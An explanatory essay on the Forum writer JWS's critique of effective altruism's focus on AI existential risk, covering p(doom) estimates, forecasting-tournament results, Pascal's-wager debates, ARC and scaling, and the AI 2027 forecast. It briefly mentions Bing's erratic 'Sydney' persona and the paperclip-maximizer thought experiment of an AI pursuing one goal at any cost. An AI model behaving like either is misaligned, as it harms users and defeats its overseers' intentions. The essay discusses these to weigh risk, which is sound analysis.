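# JWS's critique of effective altruism's prioritization of AI existential risk

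## Who is JWS, and which claim do they dispute?

JWS is the pen name of a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who argued, between 2023 and 2025, that effective altruists had prioritized the dangers of artificial intelligence too highly. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. JWS agreed that AI could do great harm and that some people should work on preventing it, but denied that this work matters overwhelmingly more than other ways of doing good, such as preventing malaria or improving the lives of farmed animals. JWS argued mostly in short posts and replies, many of which they called rough, and never developed the argument into a finished theory.

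### How AI became a leading cause

EA took shape around 2010. In 2009, philosophers at Oxford founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates what such charities achieve. Saving a life through the best of them costs about $5,000, according to the figure JWS used in 2023. The standard example is bednets against malaria, and "bednets" has become shorthand for this style of giving.

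Effective altruists call the broad problems they choose between "causes", and compare them by importance (how much good would a solution do?), tractability (how far does extra effort get?) and neglectedness (how little effort does the problem attract already?). A common way to write this down is as a product whose middle terms cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

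The last factor is neglectedness. A gift of $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to the budget of one that has $1 billion.

AI existential risk (AI x-risk) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. By the three criteria, reducing it looked like a strong cause in EA's early years, because the stakes were enormous and almost nobody worked on it. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, made the stakes even larger. The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. The word "overwhelming" is based on calculations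 like this.

JWS (2023), in *JWS's Quick takes*, a page that collects their short posts, split longtermism into the claims that future people matter, that there could be a lot of them, and that our actions now could affect their future. Only the first is a moral claim. JWS accepted it at the time and defended it with an argument from physics. Special relativity has no universal present moment, they argued, so a moral theory that discounts people for not existing "now" relies on a distinction that physics does not support. (Another user, MichaelStJules, replied that people can still do ethics relative to their own present, since human reference frames barely differ.) JWS thought it more promising to dispute the third claim by questioning whether anyone can steer the far future. In a later comment, they wrote that researchers can run a randomized trial of bednet distribution and model the benefit,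 but nobody can wait a thousand years to see whether a longtermist grant worked.

A person's p(doom) is their own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or comparably powerful AI, will arrive. AGI is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can, though writers differ on the exact threshold. Broadly, a high p(doom) makes reducing this risk look more important, and short timelines make it look more urgent.

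AI safety, the field that tries to make AI less dangerous, started as one EA cause among several. Around 2020, the careers organization 80,000 Hours could still respond to a complaint about its emphasis on AI by noting that only two of its nine priority career paths dealt directly with AI safety. By 2025 it had turned almost entirely to AGI. JWS traced the shift to an earlier move by 80,000 Hours, from global health and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate) towards existential risk, which they thought the rest of EA had followed. By JWS's account, Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), promised at EA's 2024 London conference to put principles ahead of any single cause, but also said he expected AI to remain CEA's largest focus. Many attendees noticed the tension between the two statements.

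### The Forum, and JWS by their own account

The EA Forum, run by CEA, is the movement's main public discussion site. Readers vote separately on a text's quality and on whether they agree with it, and established users can cast heavier votes. Besides full posts, the site has quick takes, which are short, informal pieces meant for draft thoughts. Each user has one page for quick takes, where only they can start a thread but anyone can reply. JWS complained more than once about silent downvotes, from which they could tell that somebody disagreed but not on which point. Another user, Jason, added that a handful of heavy votes can look like a consensus. A score on the Forum is therefore weak evidence of what EA as a whole believes. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the former head of the team responsible for the site recalls wanting a steadier stream of good writing from a small group of strong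 contributors, and says that CEA chose growth elsewhere and cut the Forum's capacity.

JWS was one of the more active contributors but published little about themselves. An earlier version of their profile read "Pro-pluralist, pro-bednet, anti-Bay EA" and identified them as a 10% pledger. "Bay" refers to the San Francisco Bay Area, home to leading AI companies and to many of the people most worried about them. JWS described themselves as an outsider living half a world away. In June 2024 they said they had recently left a day job in AI and machine learning to see whether AI research suited them. About a year later they reported being more involved in AI safety professionally than before, with views that were fairly unorthodox in that field too. This experience is relevant, but JWS never described the work in enough detail for readers to treat it as expertise, and they asked readers not to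 defer to them.

JWS's quick takes began in January 2023 with a hunt for a quotation from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. The writings that matter for the critique, or for understanding where it came from, are these:

- In June 2023 JWS lamented the hostility between researchers worried about AI x-risk and those worried about AI's present harms, and put most of the blame on the second camp.
- On 4 October 2023 they reported a change of mind, towards thinking the risk low in absolute terms but high enough to be concerned about.
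- On 25 October 2023 they asked whether any longtermist organization had published a robust calculation showing that its work could compete with the best global health charities.
- On 19 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, they feared a backlash as bad for EA as the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor.
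- On 4 and 5 June 2024, after the London conference, they called the case for AI's overwhelming importance under-argued and promised a series of posts on it.
- Later that June they published a long essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the AI researcher François Chollet, siding largely with Chollet's doubts that ever larger language models would lead to AGI.
- On 20 July 2024 they argued that Silicon Valley's political turn against AI safety was partly the movement's own fault.
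- On 16 October 2024 they tried to explain why skeptics and believers talk past each other when skeptics compare AI risk to Pascal's wager.
- In December 2024 they planned to spend 2025 developing their position on AI safety, having come to see alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as primarily a matter of political philosophy.
- In 2025 they commented on David Thorstad's philosophical case against longtermism, on the AI start-up Mechanize, and on AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress.
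- In mid-2025, probably, they said goodbye.

JWS probably posted the goodbye in summer 2025, though this date is inferred. They wrote in the post that EA's enemies had defined EA for about two and a half years, and counting from FTX's collapse in November 2022 gives roughly May 2025. They also appear to have posted it after commenting on the blogger titotal's critique of AI 2027. The critique came out in June.

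### The disputed claim

*Against the overwhelming importance of AI Safety*, the introduction to a planned series of Forum posts, most clearly states the claim JWS rejects. JWS grants that working on AI can be important and that the field will matter for the 21st century. But they "strongly doubt" that "AI is overwhelmingly the most important cause that Effective Altruism should support". They also call for EA to become less focused on AI safety and to move grant money from it to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

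Calling for money to move out of AI safety requires more support than doubting that it is overwhelmingly the most important cause. AI safety could still be the best cause by a modest margin, in which case moving the money would be a mistake. JWS faced a similar problem in June 2024, when they wrote that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within EA. Ben Millwood replied that the attention it gets within EA doesn't show whether it is neglected without some view of how much it deserves. If it deserved as much attention as climate change, it would still be neglected even if all of EA worked on it. JWS conceded that the relevant measure is neglect in the world at large, and said they should have complained instead that AI safety was too large a part of EA.

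In the same thread David Mathers, who suspected that p(doom) was below 0.1%, set out what the opposing case requires. AI must pose a non-negligible risk of extinction, and no other extinction risk can match it in size and neglectedness combined. The future must have astronomically high expected value if humanity survives the next hundred years, and safety work must make a significant difference to the odds. Mathers called none of these obvious, though he thought many in the community believed them. JWS replied that such points had received far too little argument and scrutiny for premises that shaped a movement and its funding, but did not try to refute them one by one. This complaint about the burden of proof can be fair even if all four premises are true.

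JWS said they would make the object-level case, the argument about AI itself, in a promised sequence tentatively titled "Against the overwhelming importance of AI x-risk reduction". The final title refers instead to "AI Safety", a broader target because it also covers harms well short of catastrophe. The full case seems never to have appeared. In December 2024 JWS still listed it as work for the coming year and planned to rename the sequence, but the sequence still had its old title when JWS announced on their profile that they were on the way out of EA. No post beyond the introduction can be assigned to the sequence with confidence. The Chollet essay comes closest, but it covers only one part of the argument, whether current methods lead to AGI. The rest of the critique is scattered through pieces written for other occasions over two years, during which JWS's own views kept changing.

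### Defending EA, then leaving it

For most of that time JWS also defended EA. They kept a second sequence, "Criticism of EA Criticism", to answer outside attacks. In 2023 they repeatedly urged a firmer response to Émile P. Torres, a former associate of the movement turned prominent critic. That year they also wanted Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, to prepare for hostile coverage that painted it as a shadowy cabal. Richard Ngo thought it was usually wiser to ignore such attacks when conflict drives clicks. When Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong and helped allocate money at an EA fund, wrote in June 2024 that he wished the EA community would disband, JWS suggested he resign as a grantmaker. They were upset again that August when Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, publicly distanced himself from the community, because they thought someone who had done so much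 to shape it owed it more.

JWS showed the same loyalty when writing about *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI within a few years. JWS doubted that Aschenbrenner represented EA at all, because EA was not "(yet)" just AI safety and plenty of effective altruists had disagreed with him. JWS was defending a broad EA both against its critics and against the part of it they thought had grown too dominant. By December 2024, their views had drifted so far from EA orthodoxy that they no longer expected to be a good defender of the movement.

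The farewell, *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, explains the break mainly through ethics. JWS calls themselves a virtue ethicist, someone who starts from good character, whereas a utilitarian starts from the best total outcome. They believe their relationships with particular people create obligations that they don't have to strangers. They think morality should be about doing right, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a search for "the best". In a footnote, they compare EA, seen from a certain angle, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because making them is its only goal. JWS argues that anyone who fixes one definition of the good and sets out to maximize it will end up covering the universe with that definition.

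They also deny that expected value is the only or best way to make decisions, and think that cluelessness and Knightian uncertainty defeat most cases for longtermism in practice. Cluelessness means that we can't tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad on balance. Knightian uncertainty means that no precise probability is justified. The remaining reasons are social and personal. JWS no longer knew what "EA" meant, had no close friends in it, had gotten little happiness from engaging with it for about six months, and disliked seeing criticisms go unanswered.

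None of this is an argument about AI. In the farewell, JWS gives no p(doom) or timeline, and mentions AI safety only as a field where they work and hold unorthodox views. Two of their reasons bear on AI indirectly. Without expected value reasoning about the far future, the multiplication that made AI x-risk look overwhelmingly important no longer works. But the same objection applies to any cause defended on those grounds, including preventing engineered pandemics for the sake of distant generations, and it doesn't address the fear that AI will kill people alive today. The appeal to special obligations is at least as much an objection to buying bednets for strangers as to AI safety. JWS nonetheless kept their 10% pledge.

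## How much weight can a p(doom) estimate bear?

JWS came closest to stating a p(doom) in the quick take of 4 October 2023. Over that year, JWS (2023) had moved from deep uncertainty about AI x-risk in the next 50 years or so to thinking it low but still worrying. They said their estimate was approaching that of the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

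Several of JWS's reasons concerned how people would respond to dangerous AI. JWS expected warning shots, in which a company would release a powerful system too early, the system would do serious damage, and the company would withdraw it. Their example was "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which did no catastrophic harm but showed how commercial pressure can lead a company to release a system before it is ready. JWS thought governments and the public would act after such an event. In their view, pessimists tended to ignore this reaction, either because they expected AI to become lethal without warning or because they assumed that humanity can't cooperate. JWS saw evidence against the pessimists in 2023, when politicians and voters took up the issue more readily than the AI safety community had expected. They argued that this should lower people's p(doom)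 unless alignment research had meanwhile fallen further behind.

JWS also expected early AGI to be, in the blogger titotal's phrase, a "buggy mess", and so unlikely to take over the world on its first attempt. They suspected that gains from ever larger models would slow down, and they doubted that AI could automate science, which they thought depends on creativity and explanation. They gave a thousandfold rise in capability within a year as an example of an overconfident forecast, and attributed it to the researcher Tom Davidson. Another user, Mo Putera, had read Davidson's report and couldn't find the figure in it.

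JWS still called the risk unjustifiably high, but found a p(doom) above about 90% implausible for anyone without private information. They thought the main danger lay in political institutions and great-power conflict, more than in an AI that sets out to kill everyone. This makes p(doom) harder to define. If AI helps start a nuclear war, one forecaster may count it as an AI catastrophe and another may not, and JWS doubted that anyone could cleanly separate AI risk from nuclear risk.

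### The superforecasters' record

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and debated in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Institute's 2023 results, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

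By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Several of them concerned AI, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) both groups turn out to have badly underestimated its progress on four benchmarks. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what then happened:

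| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, which gives little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts may simply expect more of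 technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on existential risk. A forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The damage to JWS's argument is real but more limited. In 2023, agreement with skilled professional forecasters looked like independent support for a low estimate. That support is weaker now, because the group least worried about AI extinction was also the most surprised by AI progress.

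### Numbers under deep uncertainty

In the same quick take, JWS expressed a more basic reservation about their estimate. They were still so uncertain that they didn't find it very meaningful to apply probabilities at all. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds, unlike in roulette. It applies to events without precedent, such as the arrival of AGI. In a 2025 comment, JWS described AI safety as an intense case of underdetermination, meaning that many incompatible theories fit the little evidence there is, so people choose between them largely on prior assumptions.

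Yet JWS used numbers a day after the October 2023 quick take, when replying to Chris Leong, who had asked why climate change was on JWS's list of risks that AI might worsen. JWS admitted that climate change was only an example and that AI might well be the larger existential risk of the two this century. But they pictured the comparison as 5% against 1%, or 1% against 0.01%, not 90% against 0.001%. They repeated that precise estimates might not be useful.

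These positions are compatible if the numbers are only rough bounds, since someone can refuse to choose between 1% and 5% and still reject 90%. Even as rough bounds, JWS's figures imply that AI is between five and a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Both AI figures are also well above the superforecasters' 0.38%, although that number covers only extinction and JWS was discussing existential risk more broadly.

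Deep uncertainty is also hard to use against one cause alone. JWS wrote in their farewell that cluelessness and Knightian uncertainty defeat most cases for longtermism in practice. One reader argued that arguments of this kind defeat the impartial case for any intervention, including bednets, because our guesses about whether its total long-run effect is good or bad are arbitrary. Another pointed out that the philosopher Hilary Greaves had tentatively drawn the opposite lesson, that cluelessness favors longtermist giving. The first reader mentioned a possible way out, though they weren't convinced by it, which is that near-term effects might decide the matter because we can at least estimate those without guessing. This would suit JWS, who liked that researchers can test bednets in a trial. But it needs a further argument for setting the unknown effects aside, which JWS never published.

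### What follows from a 1% risk?

JWS reported meeting practically nobody with extremely "doomer" beliefs at the London conference of June 2024. Joseph Miller replied that this was a selection effect, since almost everyone he had spoken to was a doomer to some extent. David Mathers thought some skeptics were making a different mistake. They call themselves anti-doomers, he wrote, while officially holding a p(doom) of about 1%, which is not low for human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

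This calculation doesn't depend on longtermism, because it counts nobody who is not already alive. Mathers concluded that people who really believe figures like 1% or 5% ought to be basically on the doomers' side, however implausible they find the most extreme estimates. Those happen to be the two figures that JWS had used for AI eight months earlier. (Mathers suspected that some people privately believe much lower numbers and say 1% because anything less sounds extreme.)

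JWS put his own p(doom) under 0.1%. He thought people with estimates below roughly that level should be nervous about using them in an expected value calculation, since someone who says 0.09% probably can't rule out a number several orders of magnitude smaller. But he thought an astronomically valuable future might still outweigh that doubt.

The 80 million figure measures the size of the problem, though, not how much anyone can reduce it. A 1% risk that nobody can reduce is no reason to spend money. Mathers's argument for making AI safety the top priority therefore needed all four of his assumptions, including that no rival risk is as large and neglected and that safety work changes the odds. JWS complained that these were under-argued, but that doesn't show his arithmetic was wrong. The better reply was in JWS's quick take from the previous October, which judged AI risk about as intractable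 as other global risks and no longer as neglected. Both judgments go against Mathers's assumptions, but JWS didn't know how AI's funding compared with funding for nuclear or biological risks.

### Is it Pascal's wager?

Skeptics often call concern about AI x-risk "Pascalian". The term refers to Blaise Pascal's 17th-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite cost. In a modern variant, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, and anyone who simply multiplies probability by payoff seems bound to hand it over. The usual answer to the skeptics is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, grants that people confuse themselves when they reason about one-in-a-billion chances, but holds that they can handle 1 in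 100 or even 1 in 10,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a Forum post, rejects the idea that someone who works on a risk of 1 in 1,000 has fallen for Pascal's wager.

On 16 October 2024 JWS suggested that such answers miss what skeptics of AI x-risk are worried about. Pascal's argument works without any evidence about whether God exists, and JWS thought the skeptics object to the same feature in arguments about AI. They don't want people to change their lives, and above all to pass laws, because of arguments from reason alone with no clear connection to an empirical record. Evidence might persuade them, but debating whether the right number is 5% or 0.5% won't.

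At least one skeptic fits this description. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay on the site From the New World, compares the political campaign over AI risk to a billion-dollar campaign for Pascal's original wager, and suggests the campaign for the wager might be more honest. Its author also complains that evidence for the underlying claims is so hard to collect. But JWS offered no examples, and the first reply to their post came from someone who did mean small probabilities.

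Michael St Jules estimated that almost anyone working on AI safety lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by at most about 50 in a million. He wouldn't devote his life to a religion on such odds, even with infinite bliss at stake, so devoting a career to AI safety also seemed Pascalian to him. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that nobody calls it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if the expected return is positive. People also vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might make nuclear war less likely.

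St Jules replied that whether acting on a small chance of affecting an outcome is Pascalian depends on how much of your life you stake on it. Voting takes only an hour, but a whole career in nuclear policy seemed Pascalian to him, as did going to war purely to decide who wins. He added that people usually have other reasons for such choices, like a sense of doing their part, and often don't consider how likely they are to affect the outcome.

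The two agreed on the number but disagreed about how much risk a person should accept when trying to do good, which no fact about AI will settle. A 1-in-20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 400,000 lives in expectation, so a risk-neutral altruist would consider it an extremely good use of a career. St Jules limits how much of his time and money he gives to risk-neutral views, so he puts more weight on the 19,999-in-20,000 chance of failure than that calculation does.

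The dispute did show that the number to argue about here is the chance that you make a difference, not p(doom). Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. Everyone then faces a 50% chance of doom, but a stranger who claims he can change the result is still a Pascal's mugger. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is respectable in AI safety, because the field is small and many of its members are not far removed from the executives and officials who make the decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy added that the Pascal's mugging worry also fails if many tiny contributions add up to a large one. By St Jules's figure, a thousand careers would cut the risk by five percentage points, so a community deciding whether to fund that many isn't relying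 on a tiny chance of making a difference.

But this only works if 50 in a million is roughly right, and that estimate comes from a model rather than from observing how much a thousand careers lower the risk of extinction. JWS's diagnosis holds up on that point, even though St Jules was objecting to something else.

### Evidence, power and legitimacy

JWS thinks the lack of evidence matters most when people seek power over others. They had argued this at length on 20 July 2024, a week after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump, when prominent technology investors were endorsing him. JWS saw the endorsements as a success for effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress and treats EA as an enemy. They said AI safety had partly brought this shift on itself, because its advocates had sought influence with officials without winning public consent for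 using it. OpenAI's board had then dismissed Sam Altman, which looked to many in Silicon Valley like a coup by doomers. At the time, JWS had thought the board might win people over if it could prove that Altman was unsafe, and had wondered why it said nothing of the kind. By July 2024 they were arguing that nobody can wield power successfully without legitimacy.

Iyngkarran Kumar thought that EA's careful style was holding it back, and asked for more hard-hitting articles. JWS strongly disagreed, replying that the standards of argument in AI safety had been too low for the power the field sought, and that people who might criminalize existing open-source models had "better bring the epistemic goods". JWS cited the blogger 1a3orn, who had accused several AI safety organizations of trying to criminalize such models. Having seen no good rebuttals, JWS took this as a sign that none existed.

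It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before a law than before a donation, since a law also binds people who reject the argument. But JWS went further and claimed that if the field had been right, its arguments would have been more convincing, which doesn't follow. Companies that would lose money from regulation are hard to convince of its merits, and JWS attributed the backlash largely to e/acc's relentless campaigning and America's culture wars, neither of which depends on who is right about AI. Declining to regulate is also a choice, and it rests on a belief about the future with no better track record.

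Greenblatt objected that JWS was reading far too much into Twitter. He also noted that two people had responded to 1a3orn and offered to talk, apparently without getting an answer. JWS conceded that Twitter is a noisy signal, but said it was one of the few signals they had from so far away, and that they still hadn't seen a good rebuttal of the article on open-source models. Richard Ngo agreed with JWS about the politics, writing that Silicon Valley's political awakening could reshape America and that Twitter was a leading indicator of it. Greenblatt didn't dispute either point, but still thought JWS relied on Twitter too much. Ngo had recently urged the AI safety movement to prioritize legitimacy and competence, in a post that JWS later picked as one of the Forum's best of 2024. But he didn't endorse JWS's view that better arguments would have won.

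JWS expected a second Trump administration to scrap President Biden's executive order on AI, and in January 2025 it did. In October 2023, JWS had counted the warm political reception of AI safety as a reason for a lower p(doom). By the same reasoning, the backlash was a reason to raise it, but in the July quick take JWS treats the backlash only as a problem for the movement.

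## Is AGI close enough to make AI safety the first priority?

Someone who thinks AGI would be dangerous may still rank AI safety below malaria if AGI is far off and nobody can tell what it will look like. JWS argued along these lines in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (June 2024), an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's interview with François Chollet. Companies had improved language models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT, largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters. JWS agreed with Chollet that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, though they warned that they might very well be wrong.

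### What ARC puzzles test

Chollet's main evidence was ARC, a set of puzzles he designed to measure general intelligence. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce its matching output exactly. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and Chollet meant them to be unlike anything on the internet so that memorized answers wouldn't help.

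People recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored about 85% on ARC. Patel doubted that they were representative of average people. The best AI entry, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, scored 34% on a hidden set of puzzles. Friends of Patel's had assumed that language models could easily solve ARC, then got 25% on the public puzzles with Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time.

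Chollet explained the gap by distinguishing skill from intelligence. Skill is being good at a particular task, which a model can achieve with enough examples. Intelligence, in his sense, is the ability to master an unfamiliar task quickly from very little data. He argued that no number of skills amounts to intelligence, because there will always be new tasks that nobody trained for. Patel objected that Chollet described the same ability as skill in a human and as memorization in a model. He also pointed out that Gemini 1.5, a Google model, could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet doubted this showed much, since a model that could really generalize like that should find ARC easy.

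JWS thought Chollet won this exchange, and also argued that a language model never really learns anything after training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn a prompt into an answer, but the weights stay fixed when it answers a prompt. Cole and Osman had partly got around this limit by training their model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles and then adjusting its weights again on the examples in each test puzzle. Chollet and JWS regarded that as a departure from simply building larger models.

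Ryan Greenblatt replied that a system can learn without changing its weights. As a model reads a prompt, its activations (the intermediate results of its computation) carry what it has picked up so far. He argued that if this doesn't count as learning, then neither does anything a person learns and holds in mind for less than a minute, since that also depends on temporary activity in the brain. JWS conceded that they needed to study the question further.

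Greenblatt had just scored 50% on a public set of ARC puzzles, which was easier than the hidden set, by having the language model GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle. JWS gave most of the credit to Greenblatt's prompts and code. Greenblatt answered that the same setup would fail almost completely with GPT-2 or GPT-3, because those models can barely program. He compared JWS's position to arguing that, because humans needed science and organizations to reach the moon, they didn't go there. The dispute matters because almost nobody claimed that scale was enough on its own. Patel's friends thought that scale was the hard part and that the missing pieces would be easy to add, while JWS thought they would be harder than scale.

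### From a plateau to a lower priority

JWS argued that if Chollet is right and scaled-up language models won't become AGI, then AGI has to come from a method nobody has found yet, and we know very little about what it will look like. Researchers can't do much to make an unknown system safe, so safety work becomes less tractable. JWS added that only people who believe in scaling can reduce their uncertainty enough to calculate the value of AI safety. They concluded that if Chollet is right, this is strong evidence that safety work isn't overwhelmingly valuable and may not even be among the most promising ways to help the world.

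JWS accused the other side of assuming what it needed to prove. Tom Davidson had built a model for Open Philanthropy of how quickly AI might reach and surpass human level. It estimates how much computing power AGI would require and how soon companies could have it, accounting for AI's help with research along the way. Davidson's summary states that in this framework AGI comes from improving and scaling current methods, without a new paradigm, an assumption JWS called "everything".

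One commenter thought JWS was overstating this, since Davidson's model also allows for many small improvements in algorithms that add up to a large one. But the commenter agreed that such models assume AGI needs no large, sudden breakthrough, so JWS was right that they can't settle the dispute with Chollet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added that Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier report Davidson had built on, left breakthroughs out on purpose and considered them a reason to think her timelines were too long. If enough computing power would eventually produce AGI anyway, a new idea can only bring the date forward.

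JWS was harsher about Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which had come out the same month. Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that automated researchers would soon build something far smarter than humans. JWS complained that Patel had grilled Chollet for an hour but spent four hours "mostly soft-balling" Aschenbrenner, whose views they thought needed the grilling far more. In a separate comment, they objected to his claim that only AI research needs to be automated. They argued that an AI able to do such research would already have to be an AGI, so the claim skips the hardest step. Aschenbrenner does address this in his essay, arguing that the job is fairly straightforward and that several of the field's biggest advances were simple tweaks. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also thought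 Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### Aliens with no arrival date

Byrnes agreed with JWS and Chollet that language models would probably plateau, but thought that work on AI safety was overwhelmingly valuable anyway. He explained why with an allegory in which a fast-breeding species of aliens, far better than humans at science, business and politics, is almost certainly coming to Earth. Nobody knows when they will arrive or whether they will care about human welfare. People have warned about them for decades, and almost nobody has listened. Then a scientist, Dr. S, points at some dots in the sky and announces that these are the aliens, that they have certain specific properties, and that they may land in five to ten years. Interest in preparing surges, until the dots turn out to be small meteors.

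In the allegory, the aliens are AGIs and the dots are language models. Byrnes argued that Dr. S's mistake isn't evidence against preparing for the aliens, and that it only leaves the case for preparing where it was before he spoke. He also argued that there would be useful work to do. Researchers know something about how the human brain works, and AGI may well use similar algorithms, so they can plan for that case, as Byrnes does in his own research. Others can explain the basic dangers to the public, or build institutions through which companies and governments could cooperate on safety. In another thread he noted that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Nick Bostrom had made the case for worrying about AI before anyone had built a modern language model.

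JWS disputed the start of the allegory because they didn't think anyone knew that the aliens were coming. They saw no sign of aliens in the sky, and there were people and animals to help right now. If they pointed their telescope at the coordinates Dr. S gave and found meteors, they would be very upset to see effective altruists still funding a giant anti-alien laser instead of bednets. But if Dr. S were right and the aliens were on their way, JWS said, AI would be a primary concern. They also suspected that a true "digital being" would have to maintain itself somewhat as living things do, which would make it quite unlike a paperclip maximizer, but they called this speculative and wouldn't bet humanity's future on it.

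This reply abandons the original inference. JWS had used Chollet's view of language models to argue that AI safety is less valuable, and Byrnes accepted the premise. To answer him, JWS also had to claim that nobody has good reason to expect AGI soon enough to be worth planning for. As Byrnes pointed out, Chollet himself expected it between 2038 and 2048, slightly earlier than Cotra's median of 2050. JWS also accepted that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so it's odd to say there is no sign of it at all.

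When Greenblatt asked whether JWS put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10%, JWS wouldn't give a number, citing Knightian uncertainty. Greenblatt thought that AI would be hard to beat as an existential risk even on quite long timelines. He saw biological risk as the main competitor, along with nuclear war if a collapse of civilization would do permanent damage. He conceded that longer timelines might weaken the case for technical safety research compared with other ways of making AI go well. JWS replied that this ranking depended on contestable beliefs about value and the far future. That is a fair objection to calling AI safety overwhelmingly important, but it isn't evidence that AGI is further away. Another Forum user noted that Chollet's view should widen the range of possible dates for AGI in both directions, because if only one idea is missing, somebody could have that idea tomorrow.

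### The AI 2027 forecast

A year later JWS returned to timelines through titotal's critique of AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. The scenario rests on a forecast of when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extends a trend in AI models' time horizons, as measured by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) criticizes both the forecast's structure and its code.

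Much of the argument was about the shape of the curve. In exponential growth, each doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. The forecasters also put 45% weight on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The forecasters argued that something like this has to happen eventually, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. But that argument doesn't establish when the speedup begins or how strong it is.

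JWS, who had commented on a draft of titotal's critique, singled out the part showing that six curves predicting very different futures all fit METR's data. Because infinitely many other curves could also fit the 11 data points, JWS argued, forecasters had to choose between them using prior arguments about how AI develops, and someone who rejected those arguments would learn nothing from the forecast's dates. JWS still thought the exercise could be useful for making its assumptions explicit, and praised the forecasters for engaging with criticism.

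When another user asked which better model to base their life decisions on, JWS replied that a bad model can be worse than none. JWS cited the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. JWS suggested relying on common-sense rules, the best available explanation of the world, or methods designed for deep uncertainty. The other user had meant "model" loosely enough to include intuition, which removes some of the disagreement.

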